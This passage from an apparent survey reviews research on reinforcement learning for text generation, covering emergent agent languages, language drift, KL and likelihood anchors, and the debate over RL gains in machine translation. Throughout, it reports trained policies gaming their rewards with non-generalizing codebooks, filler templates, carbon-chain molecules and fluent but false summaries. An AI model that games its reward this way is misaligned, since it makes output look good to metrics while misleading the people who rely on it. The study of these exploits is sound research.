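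In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Das, Kottur and colleagues gave the questioner three symbols and the answerer four. The agents came to use X to ask about color, Y about shape and Z about style, and the answer to each question had a consistent meaning. But when the answerer had 64 symbols or more, it used a different symbol for each object, whatever the question.

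Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, varied the number of symbols and the answerer's memory. Both agents got a reward of 1 if the questioner named both attributes correctly and −10 otherwise. They trained on 80% of the objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct, training objects | Correct, new objects |
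|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents solved the task perfectly in training. With 64 symbols, two answers allow 4,096 combinations, and the agents used them as a codebook with entries for each training object, so a new object had no entry.

The questioner put the whole task into its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols together as a code for a pair of values, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first. The agents did this even though they had what looks like the ideal vocabulary, with three symbols for the attributes and twelve for their values.

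Only the third pair used each symbol consistently, because its answerer had no memory and could not tell the first round from the second. A symbol therefore had to mean the same thing in both rounds, which let the agents describe combinations they had never seen. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test of 78 cases (13 objects with six tasks each). That is a small test, but the difference between 20 and 58 correct answers is too large to be due to chance.

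Kottur and colleagues note that using separate words for separate attributes was one of the optimal policies, but that the agents tended to learn other codes that worked equally well. The readable language and the other codes all earned the full reward on the training objects, so the reward did not favor the readable one.

Das and colleagues first trained their agents on human conversations about photographs, so that the agents would not invent an uninterpretable language. The questioner had to estimate a vector representing the image, and the reward for each exchange was how much closer the answer brought the estimate to the true vector. The researchers report that the questioner learned to ask questions that its partner was good at answering. Agents trained this way also tended to repeat themselves. *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (2019) adds a term that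 rewards varied questions, and reports less repetition, better task results and more fluent dialogue.

### Measuring drift in a translation game

Negotiations and guessing games have no reference for what a message should have been, which makes drift hard to measure. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game with such a reference. Agent A reads a French image caption and writes an English message, and agent B translates the message into German. A's reward is the log-probability that B assigns to the correct German caption. The data also contain an English version of each caption, which the researchers used only to measure how far A's messages had drifted from English.

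They pre-trained both agents as translators on TED talks. On the captions, B then continued with likelihood training while A trained by REINFORCE. Lee and colleagues tried two additions to A's reward for a message $m$:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{\mathrm{LM}} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid m).$$

The second term comes from a language model and is high if the message is plausible English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures and is high if the message fits the picture. Lee and colleagues call this grounding. The table gives BLEU scores for both languages, averaged over three runs where A was trained. The language model in these experiments was trained on Wikipedia text.

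| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the task reward alone cut the English score by more than half and raised German BLEU only 2.1 points above the result with A held fixed. Agents that stayed closer to English also produced better German. Like the summarizer trained on ROUGE alone, the drifting policy did better than its starting point but worse than it would have with good language. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms helped by narrowing the range of messages to explore.

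The drifted messages still consisted mostly of English words. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. B translated this as an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, which was correct except for the shirt. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child", and in the paper's example B translated "punk" as the German word for child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have learned this use while they trained together.

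Some of this drift may have increased the reward. The agents trained on the task reward alone used frequent words much less often than those words appear in English. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because such words carry little information about the picture. Repeating "table" may have made the message more reliable. The reward also gave A no incentive to end its messages, which became so long that the researchers capped them at the length of the French caption. So even a reward that doesn't measure grammar can favor ungrammatical messages if the listener needs only the content words.

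The language-model term did the most to keep the messages English. It raised the English score by 9.3 points with the Wikipedia model and by 12.7 with a model trained on COCO captions. The image term added 1.8 points on its own and 1.1 to 2.0 points when combined with a language model. The image term's gains are small given that scores across three runs had a standard deviation of up to 1.9, but the difference was significant in a paired comparison of messages from the middle run of each version ($p < 0.02$).

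BLEU may understate the image term's contribution, since it gives a missing article as much weight as a missing noun. On a separate set of TED sentences, Lee and colleagues measured the share of adjectives in the English reference that also appeared in the message. It was 32% with the task reward alone, 21% with the language-model term and 33% with both. In the example of the old man, the agent with only the language-model term wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is readable but omits the jacket's color. It also added quotation marks at the end, which are common in language-model training text but rare in captions. With both terms, the message was "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

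*Dialog without Dialog* (2020) describes the same problem in image-guessing games, where fine-tuning on task success alone made the language ungrammatical and sometimes turned it into "unintelligible code". Its remedy is to teach the questioner how to ask questions about pictures in pre-training, and only which questions to ask in fine-tuning. This agent adapted to new tasks better than a baseline chosen for its language, and its language degraded less than that of a baseline trained only for the task.

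## 2016 to 2020: keeping the text fluent with likelihood terms and language-model rewards

The summarizer trained on ROUGE wrote readable text once its training included a likelihood loss alongside the reward, and the agents in the French-to-German translation game stayed closer to English when a language model scored their messages. Both additions are fluency anchors, which are training terms or constraints that keep a policy close to ordinary language while it optimizes a reward. Researchers tried several kinds between 2016 and 2020. Each kind prevents some ways of gaming a reward but not others, and the mathematics shows fairly precisely which ones it prevents.

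### A weighted sum of reward and likelihood

Paulus and colleagues joined the two losses with a single weight:

$$L = \gamma L_{\mathrm{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\mathrm{ml}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{rl}}$ is the self-critical loss, where $y^s$ is the sampled summary and $\hat y$ is the greedy one, and $L_{\mathrm{ml}}$ is the likelihood loss on the reference $y^*$. MIXER had phased out the likelihood loss by the end of its schedule, but Paulus and colleagues kept it throughout training. They expected it to help readability because it in effect trains a language model that also takes the article as input.

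Every training step therefore produces two sets of updates. With $p_t$ again for the predicted probabilities and $\mathbf 1(w)$ for the vector that marks word $w$, the gradients are

$$\text{sampled tokens: } \gamma\,\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\big(p_t-\mathbf 1(y^s_t)\big) \qquad \text{reference tokens: } (1-\gamma)\big(p_t-\mathbf 1(y^*_t)\big).$$

The reinforcement learning loss had a weight of $\gamma = 0.9984$, which left 0.0016 for the likelihood. The paper doesn't work out how the two compare per token. If the sample beats the greedy summary by 0.05 on ROUGE-L, each sampled token has a weight of $0.9984 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0499$, about 31 times that of a reference token.

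One reason is that the reward term is often zero, which happens whenever the sampled summary is identical to the greedy one or gets the same score. If a policy gives the most likely token a probability of 0.99 at each of 50 steps, 61% of its samples are identical to the greedy summary, and it learns from those only through the likelihood term. The reward term also changes sign from sample to sample, while the likelihood term always favours the words in the human-written summary.

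The vectors in the two gradients also differ in size. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.95 to a full stop that cuts a sentence short, and 0.01 to the word the human wrote at a similar point. The gradient entry is then 0.05 for the full stop and 0.99 for the human's word, so the ratio of 31 shrinks to 1.6. The likelihood term is strongest where the policy gives the human's word a very low probability.

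A simple model shows where the balance lies. At some point the human writer always uses a certain token, and another token would raise the expected reward by $\delta$. If the policy gives the human's token a probability $\pi$ and the other token the rest, training maximizes $\gamma\delta(1-\pi) + (1-\gamma)\log\pi$, and the best value is

$$\pi = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,\delta} = \frac{1}{624\,\delta},$$

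or 1 if this exceeds 1. Recall the 50-token summary whose expected score rose from 0.388 to 0.390 when the policy added a word with a 0.3 chance of matching. If the human summary ends at that point, $\delta$ is 0.002 and the policy still ends there about 80% of the time. With the reward alone it would never end there, because any positive $\delta$ drives $\pi$ to zero. If the gain is 0.01, however, the human's choice keeps only 16%.

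So a weight of 0.0016 is about right for countering the tiny gains from padding, but far too small to counter a large one. The model leaves out a good deal, including the variation among human writers and the fact that the likelihood term trains only on human prefixes. Training therefore provides no reference continuation for a fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has." The policy will write ordinary sentences after such a fragment only if what it learned on human prefixes carries over.

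### Testing the weight

Paulus and colleagues reported only one value of $\gamma$, so their paper doesn't show how readability depends on it. Two translation studies varied the mixture. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, gave the likelihood term a weight of $\alpha$ and the reward term $1-\alpha$, and tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, did much the same with minimum risk training. Both studies settled on a likelihood weight of 0.3. The table gives BLEU on the test sets. The last column comes from Edunov and colleagues, and the others from Wu, Tian and colleagues.

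| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 | 32.21 |
| Reward only | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 | 32.45 |
| Mixed | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 | 32.85 |

In all four columns, the mixture scores higher on the rewarded metric than the reward alone does. The differences are small, between 0.16 and 0.40 points, but Wu, Tian and colleagues averaged at least five runs per setting, and in a related comparison by Edunov and colleagues, five runs of the same method differed by only about 0.1. In the summarization experiment, the mixture had lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points. The results may differ because a summarizer could raise ROUGE by writing fragments, which the likelihood term discouraged, while a translator scored by BLEU had less to gain from broken text. Neither study collected human ratings, so they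 show that mixing helps BLEU but not whether it improves fluency.

The weights 0.3 and 0.0016 can't be compared directly because the rewards have different scales. Wu, Tian and colleagues multiplied the BLEU reward by the length of the reference. Going by the formulas as printed, for a 25-token sentence their likelihood term counts about ten times as much relative to the score as it did in the summarizer. This balance is almost exactly the same as in the mixed loss that Wu and colleagues had used for Google's translation system.

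Edunov and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two losses. One version chose a loss at random for each sentence, somewhat as Facebook's negotiation agents had alternated between reward and likelihood updates, and reached 32.61. Another used the reward only on sentences where the model's token-level loss was no worse than that of a fixed likelihood model, and used likelihood on the rest. It reached 32.79, nearly as much as the weighted sum.

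Shen and colleagues had added the reference to the sampled candidates in minimum risk training, which seemed to provide some likelihood training without a separate likelihood term. Edunov and colleagues found that this can destabilize training, because the model learns to give low probability to nearly everything while still ranking the reference slightly higher. The risk formula uses only the ratios of probabilities within the candidate set, so it treats a reference with a probability of $10^{-40}$ as highly probable when the other candidates are at $10^{-42}$. A separate likelihood term doesn't have this problem because it depends on the reference's actual probability.

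The likelihood term also didn't ensure that gains on one metric carried over to others. When Edunov and colleagues trained a model on news headlines with the combined objective, using ROUGE-1 as the reward, ROUGE-1 rose from 36.53 to 36.96 but ROUGE-2 fell from 18.10 to 17.61. Researchers still kept the combination. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) describes BRIO, a summarizer from the same year that learns to rank its own candidate summaries by a metric such as ROUGE while token-level training continues.

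### Rewarding probable text

A likelihood term needs references, and it trains the policy only on the words people wrote. A separate language model can score the policy's own output without references. As in the translation game, the reward can include $\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)$, the log of the probability that the language model gives to the text $y$. "In. . . And. ." gets a low score because it is improbable English.

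Taken alone, this reward has a bad optimum. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y),$$

which is a weighted average of fixed numbers. The way to maximize a weighted average is to put all the weight on the largest number, so the best policy writes the single most probable text every time. If the language model doesn't see the input, that text is the same for every article or question. It also tends to be short, since each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Adding a task reward $R$ changes which text wins but not the form of the solution, because $R(y) + \beta \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)$ is still a fixed number for each text.

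The remedy is to reward variety too. The entropy of the policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is zero if the policy always writes the same text and grows as it spreads its probability. Adding it to the expected log-probability gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)] + H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A log-probability reward plus entropy is thus a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed model. The full objective and its optimum are

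$$J = \mathbb E_\pi[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute $\log p_{\mathrm{LM}} = \log\pi^* - R/\beta + \log Z$ into $J$. The reward cancels and leaves $J = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

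For example, suppose only three texts are possible. A generic text has a probability of 0.6 under the language model and a reward of 0.2, a specific text has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.4, and a fragment has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 0.5.

| $\beta$ | Log-probability reward: policy always writes | KL penalty: generic | KL penalty: specific | KL penalty: fragment |
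|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | generic | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.1 | specific | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.01 | specific | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.005 | fragment | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a high $\beta$, the log-probability reward produces only the generic text, while the KL penalty produces both normal texts. With a low enough $\beta$, both methods end up producing the fragment. A large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty on a bad text, unless the language model gives that text zero probability, because zero times any factor is still zero.

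The KL penalty also discourages occasional garbage more strongly than the likelihood term does. Suppose a policy writes ordinary text half the time and the one-in-a-million fragment the other half. The likelihood loss on a human text rises by only 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because the text is still half as probable as before. The KL divergence is 6.2, because the policy now often writes something to which the language model assigns a very low probability. The divergence grows further as that probability falls.

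### Sequence Tutor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) introduced this penalty for fine-tuning sequence generators in *Sequence Tutor*. They objected that methods such as MIXER use likelihood training only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrites. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the likelihood-trained network and penalizes divergence from it throughout reward training.

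They tested it on melodies and molecules rather than prose. For the melodies, they trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. Before reward training, 63.3% of the notes in the network's melodies belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. Reward training cut that to 0.03% or less. A policy trained on the rules with no anchor chose notes to which the frozen copy of the network assigned an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for a random choice among the 38 possible actions. The anchored policies stayed well above that level.

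Listeners recruited online preferred the melodies of all the anchored versions to the likelihood model's. But they didn't hear the unanchored policy, so we can't tell from the study how much the anchor improved the sound. Entropy didn't show its expected advantage. The ratings of a version trained on the log-probability reward without the entropy term did not differ significantly from those of the best KL version. But Jaques and colleagues generated that version's melodies by sampling notes from its estimated values after training, instead of using its deterministic policy, and this restored some of the variety that its objective lacked.

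A different weakness appeared when the model generated molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. The reward favoured valid strings with the properties of a good drug. The policy learned to score well with "N" alone or with a long run of "C", a chain of carbon atoms that gets an unrealistically high value on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. Even then the policy favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a general measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They point out that carbon is highly probable under the original model, and a KL penalty can't discourage an exploit that the original model already makes likely.

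### Summaries without references

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a news summarizer with no reference summaries at all, so the reward had to supply both content and language. The summarizer started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on general text. For each article, the procedure was:

1. Remove every occurrence of the 15 most distinctive words from the article.
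2. Have the summarizer write a summary of the full article within a word limit.
3. Give the summary and the gapped article to a second network, which fills in the gaps. The coverage score is the share it gets right, minus the share it gets right with no summary.
4. Score the summary's fluency with another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on news. The fluency score is the log-probability, rescaled so that it usually lies between 0 and 1.
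5. Update the summarizer by self-critical training on $5 \times \text{coverage} + \text{fluency}$.

Coverage alone would not reward the summarizer for using articles, pronouns or punctuation, because these are never missing from the gapped text. Laban and colleagues also froze both scoring networks, since networks that learn together might "coordinate and cheat". The dialogue experiments with two learning agents had shown an example of this.

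Even with the fluency term, training produced three kinds of bad summary, and each needed its own penalty of 2 points, most of what a typical summary earned. The first penalty applied to any summary that repeated a three-word sequence. The second applied to any summary without an end token, because summaries cut off at the word limit often stopped mid-sentence. The third was for a template the summarizer had learned, "X talks with Y about the Z", which it filled with names and keywords from each article. The training program checked the latest 100 summaries and applied this penalty if one word appeared at the same position in more than half of them.

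One would expect this template from the mathematics of log-probability rewards. It is fluent and suits any article, and filling its slots earns a little coverage whether or not the people named ever talked. With the penalties in place, each of the three faults appeared in at most 5% of the final summaries.

On CNN/Daily Mail the system reached a ROUGE-1 score of 37.7 without having seen a reference, compared with 39.5 for the pointer-generator, a well-known system of 2017 that learned from them. Laban then labelled 200 summaries from each of three systems for errors, without knowing which system had written which:

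| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.508 | 7% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 24% |

The higher a system's fluency score, the worse its grammar. The Summary Loop even scored higher on fluency than the human summaries, which got 0.612. With one labeller and 200 summaries per system, the difference between 15% and 18% could be chance, but the difference between 7% and 18% is too large for chance. Copying also confounds the comparison of anchors. Passages of eleven or more words copied from the article make up 84% of the pointer-generator's text and 26% of the Summary Loop's, and copied sentences keep the article's grammar.

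Still, the results show that log-probability is a poor measure of grammar once a policy has trained on it. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours likely word sequences, which need not be grammatical. It also undervalues good but unusual writing, such as the human-written headline "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap", which scored 0.16. The fluency score also had a modest weight in the reward. If each removed keyword occurs once, filling one more gap correctly adds a third of a point, the same as raising fluency by a third of its full range.

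### Choosing sentences instead of words

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, used the reward to train only the selection of sentences, not their wording. An extractor network selects sentences from the article, and an abstractor network shortens and paraphrases each one. The reference summaries aren't labelled with the article sentence that each summary sentence came from, so Chen and Bansal paired each summary sentence with the article sentence that scored highest on ROUGE-L recall. They first trained both networks on these pairs to maximize likelihood.

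Then reinforcement learning trained the extractor alone. When the extractor picked a sentence, the fixed abstractor rewrote it, and the reward was the rewritten sentence's ROUGE-L score against the corresponding reference sentence. The extractor could also choose to stop, and its reward for stopping was the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Sentences beyond the number in the reference received no reward, which discouraged padding.

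With this design, the extractor can pick a useless sentence, but it can't cut one off after "Lewis Hamilton has", because none of its actions alters a sentence. Picking four sentences in order from a 30-sentence article allows 657,720 choices, while writing 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{235}$, nearly all of them gibberish. Chen and Bansal report the best ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail at the time, and a human evaluation in which their summaries were as fluent as those of a conventional model.

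In preliminary experiments, they also extended the reward to the abstractor, but this didn't improve ROUGE scores. They suspected that training each sentence separately made the sentences repeat one another. Without a higher score, there was little reason to risk making the text less fluent.

The drawback is a narrower kind of summary. The design assumes that every summary sentence comes from one article sentence, so it can't merge two. By contrast, Laban counted merged sentences in 121 of the 200 Summary Loop summaries, and 71 of those 121 were free of errors. The abstractor also receives only one sentence at a time. If that sentence begins with "he", the abstractor has no information about who "he" is, and the summary may seem to refer to someone else. The reward isn't used to train the abstractor, so any fault it learned from likelihood training remains.

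### More than one reward

Another approach was to broaden the reward. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) built on the 2017 summarizer and its mixed loss, with the same $\gamma$. They objected that such systems copy. Only 29% of four-word sequences in the mixed version's summaries were absent from the article, compared with 81% in human summaries. Much of the readability that raters had credited to the mixed version may therefore have come from wording copied from the journalists' articles.

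The reward was $0.9 \times \text{ROUGE-L} + 0.1 \times \text{novelty}$, where novelty is the share of the summary's three-word sequences that don't occur in the article, multiplied by the summary's length relative to the reference. The length factor stops the policy from getting a high score with a few new words. As written, it also doubles the novelty score of a summary twice as long as the reference.

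A novelty reward is easy to game, because almost any random string of words is new. Kryściński and colleagues illustrated this with a baseline that inserted random words into finished summaries. It raised the share of new words from 2.5% to 3.1% and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.6 points. Other parts of the system therefore had to keep the text readable: the ROUGE reward, the likelihood term, and a language model trained on the reference summaries and built into the decoder, where it helped choose each word that wasn't copied.

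Training this model on ROUGE without the novelty reward made it copy more, reducing the share of new three-word sequences on the validation set from 26% to 20%. Adding the novelty reward raised the share to 37% and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.3 points. Kryściński and colleagues report that people rated the result about as highly as the best existing systems. The summary they chose to print still says that a policeman "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital", an error that neither ROUGE nor the novelty reward is designed to catch.

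Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, aimed at content instead. One of their rewards favours salient information, and the other favours entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. They used the two rewards in alternate batches of training data rather than adding them together, which avoids having to choose weights for scores on different scales. According to figures quoted by Kryściński and colleagues, the entailment reward raised ROUGE-1 from 40.36 to 40.43. The small gain isn't evidence against the reward, because ROUGE doesn't measure most of what an entailment reward is meant to improve. For example, adding "not" to a sentence in a summary can reverse its meaning but reduces its word overlap with the reference summary by almost nothing.

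### Fluent and false

The anchors differ in what they require, which partly decided who could use them:

| Anchor | What it needs | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | References | Unusual text with a large enough reward |
| Log-probability reward | A language model | Generic text and templates |
| KL penalty | A frozen copy of the starting model | Exploits that the copy considers likely |
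| Fixed rewriter | A second network and matched sentence pairs | The rewriter's own errors |

Of these methods, only the fixed rewriter makes some outputs impossible, as did the limits that Guo and colleagues placed on four-word runs in image captions. The others penalize exploits, and whether a policy still uses one depends on the penalty's weight and on how much reward the exploit brings.

None of these methods checks whether the text is true. A language model that scores a summary without the article as input can't distinguish a correct summary from a false one in equally good English. One Summary Loop output stated that British couples were choosing religious ceremonies, when the article reported that such ceremonies had fallen out of favour. The likelihood term does depend on the article, but it rewards the words a human would probably use, and a wrong name can be nearly as probable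 as the right one.

Reinforcement learning isn't the main cause of these inaccuracies. Of the three systems that Laban and colleagues checked, Bottom-Up had the most inaccurate summaries, at 31%, and it learned from references. The pointer-generator had the fewest, and it also copied the most. Systems that rewrite more have more chances to make mistakes, and training for fluency makes those mistakes harder to notice. Readers can see that "In. . . And. ." is wrong, but they have no reason to doubt a well-formed sentence about weddings. Laban and colleagues suggested adding a fact-checking model to the reward, but the policy could exploit that model too.

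## 2018 to 2021: whether the reward caused the gains

Captioning and summarization models trained on automatic metrics produced visibly broken sentences, but translation models trained on BLEU seldom did. Perhaps the source sentence leaves a translation model little room to add fragments that would raise its score. Another possibility is that the training barely changed the translation models. Researchers argued over this between 2018 and 2021, and critics suspected that even the small gains in BLEU had little to do with the reward.

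An early hint came from Wu, Tian and colleagues' study of mixing reward and likelihood losses. They also tried subtracting a learned baseline from the reward, which changed BLEU by at most 0.04 points on three large translation tasks. They attributed this to the model concentrating its probability on so few translations that any sample is fairly typical, which leaves little noise for a baseline to remove. If so, the samples also contain little that the model wouldn't have written anyway.

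### Learning only from likely words

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) made this a general objection. Policy gradient learns from the tokens it samples, and a pretrained translator mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Each partial translation comes up only a handful of times in training, so a better but less likely word may never be sampled. They therefore predicted that training would increase peakiness, the concentration of probability on the few most likely tokens, whether or not those tokens were the best.

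The first experiment simulated a model that predicts a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translator. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the other tokens among the ten most likely, and 0 for the rest. If the target started in second place, REINFORCE made it the most likely token. If it started third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough to move it to first place. If it started lower, its probability hardly rose in a million steps. The learning rate was about a thousand times higher than is usual in translation, because lower rates brought no improvement.

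The real translator already ranked the correct next token first in about two thirds of cases. In about half of the rest, it ranked the correct token fourth or lower, so judging by the simulation, training had little chance of correcting those errors.

But the simulation may be too pessimistic. It treats each context separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one sentence can affect its output for others. In image captioning, for example, likelihood training must have made the end token very improbable after "with a", yet Guo's self-critical models often stopped there. The phrase fits thousands of images, and the reward for stopping after it probably added up across them. The simulation also used no baseline, although Choshen and colleagues report that centering the rewards around zero made their simulations converge faster.

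The critics then trained a full German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. The system ranked more of the correct tokens first and fewer second, with little consistent change in the lower ranks. When the critics repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every sample, BLEU rose to 30.72.

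A constant reward contains no information about translation quality, so Choshen and colleagues suspected that part of the usual gain came from peakiness. They also suspected this because subtracting a constant from the BLEU reward, so that it averaged zero, stopped their translation system from learning when it should have made learning easier.

### Why a constant reward has any effect

Suppose a policy chooses among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and every choice earns a reward of 1. If it samples token $i$, REINFORCE changes the logits (the network's outputs before the softmax) by $\eta(\mathbf 1(i) - p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf 1(i)$ is the vector with 1 for token $i$ and 0 for the others. The average change is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

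But training takes a step after each sample or small batch, not after averaging over every possible sample. The table shows the policy after one step from a single sample, with a deliberately large $\eta$ of 1.

| Sampled token | Chance | New A | New B | New C | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| B | 30% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| C | 10% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

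The entropy starts at 0.90 and averages 0.81 after the step, so the policy has become sharper on average. The step makes whichever token the policy samples more likely. That token is usually A, so A usually becomes even more likely to be sampled next.

A's losses are rarer than its gains but larger, and its average probability falls slightly, to 0.58. With many samples from the same context, those losses would offset much of the gain, but real training takes only a few. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, there is at least a 77% chance that five samples will all be that token, in which case its probability only rises.

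The effect depends heavily on the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average drop in entropy in this example is less than a hundredth as large. Two systems trained on the same constant reward with different step sizes could therefore behave quite differently.

A baseline removes the effect completely, because if every sample earns 1 and the baseline is also 1, every update is zero. Minimum risk training, self-critical training and the method Google's researchers used in 2016 all have a built-in baseline, so a constant reward produces no updates in them either. The constant-reward experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about these methods, although they too can sharpen a policy when the reward varies.

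Chung, Thomas and colleagues later showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that a baseline can affect which action a policy learns, as well as how noisy its updates are. They trained policies to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a less than 1% chance of choosing the best. They compared two baselines that gave equally noisy updates, one higher than the other. With the lower baseline, the updates reinforced more of the sampled actions, and some runs settled permanently on the second-best action. With the higher one, all 15 runs found the best action. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, but Chung and colleagues saw similar patterns with ordinary policy gradient.

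### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the critics had tested too few settings. They trained models to translate German TED talks into English, starting from two different models. One had already been trained on the same 159,392 TED sentence pairs. The other had been trained on 3.9 million pairs from another domain, so it had much more left to learn about the talks. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks, with the reward-trained results averaged over three runs.

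| Training on the talks | Model from the same domain | Model from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Same, with sharper sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on references | – | 29.38 |

The model already trained on the talks gained only about half a point with the best method. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that gains are generally this small when a model is trained again on data it has already seen, which might explain why a constant reward had looked as good as BLEU in 2019. The model trained on another domain gained up to 4.5 points with policy gradient and up to 6.7 with minimum risk training.

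In the new domain, the constant reward made the translations worse at the usual learning rate. The unchanged score of 20.35 in the table probably means the researchers kept the model from before the decline. A learning rate ten times lower raised the score by only 0.09 on average. Training the model on its own translations of the new sentences did no better, so seeing those sentences can't explain the gains either.

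Measurements of peakiness explain the failure. In the new domain, the constant reward raised the average probability of the top token from about 0.45 to 0.97, making this the peakiest policy in the comparison, but it lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.12. The BLEU reward with a baseline raised the top token's probability almost as much, and it raised the correct token's by 0.10. Making a policy peakier helps where the top token is already correct, which is often not the case in an unfamiliar domain.

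Peakiness may still have contributed to some of the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer varied the sampling temperature, with higher temperatures making a policy's choices more varied. In the new domain, policy gradient without a baseline reached 23.82 BLEU at a temperature of 0.8 and 21.58 at 1.2, and the higher-scoring policy was also peakier. This pattern fits the critics' theory, but the result with a constant reward shows that peakiness alone was not enough to produce the gains.

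Kiegeland and Kreutzer write in their reply that the earlier analysis missed baselines, but Choshen and colleagues did try one, and it stopped their system from learning. In the 2021 experiments, using a running average of past rewards as the baseline improved both models. The two groups used different data, code and settings, and neither paper explains why their results differed.

The reply is also limited in practice, because the BLEU reward required a reference for every training sentence, and ordinary likelihood training on those references reached 29.38 BLEU, well above any reward-trained system. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU as a stand-in for human feedback, for cases where people can rate a translation but nobody has written a reference.

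Three of the critics then looked for ways to make less likely words easier to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) cut the output vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 word pieces to 1,000. They trained with a mix of minimum risk training and a likelihood loss, and the average gain across four languages rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points. More of the low-ranked correct tokens also moved up. The models with small vocabularies still scored lower overall than those with large ones.

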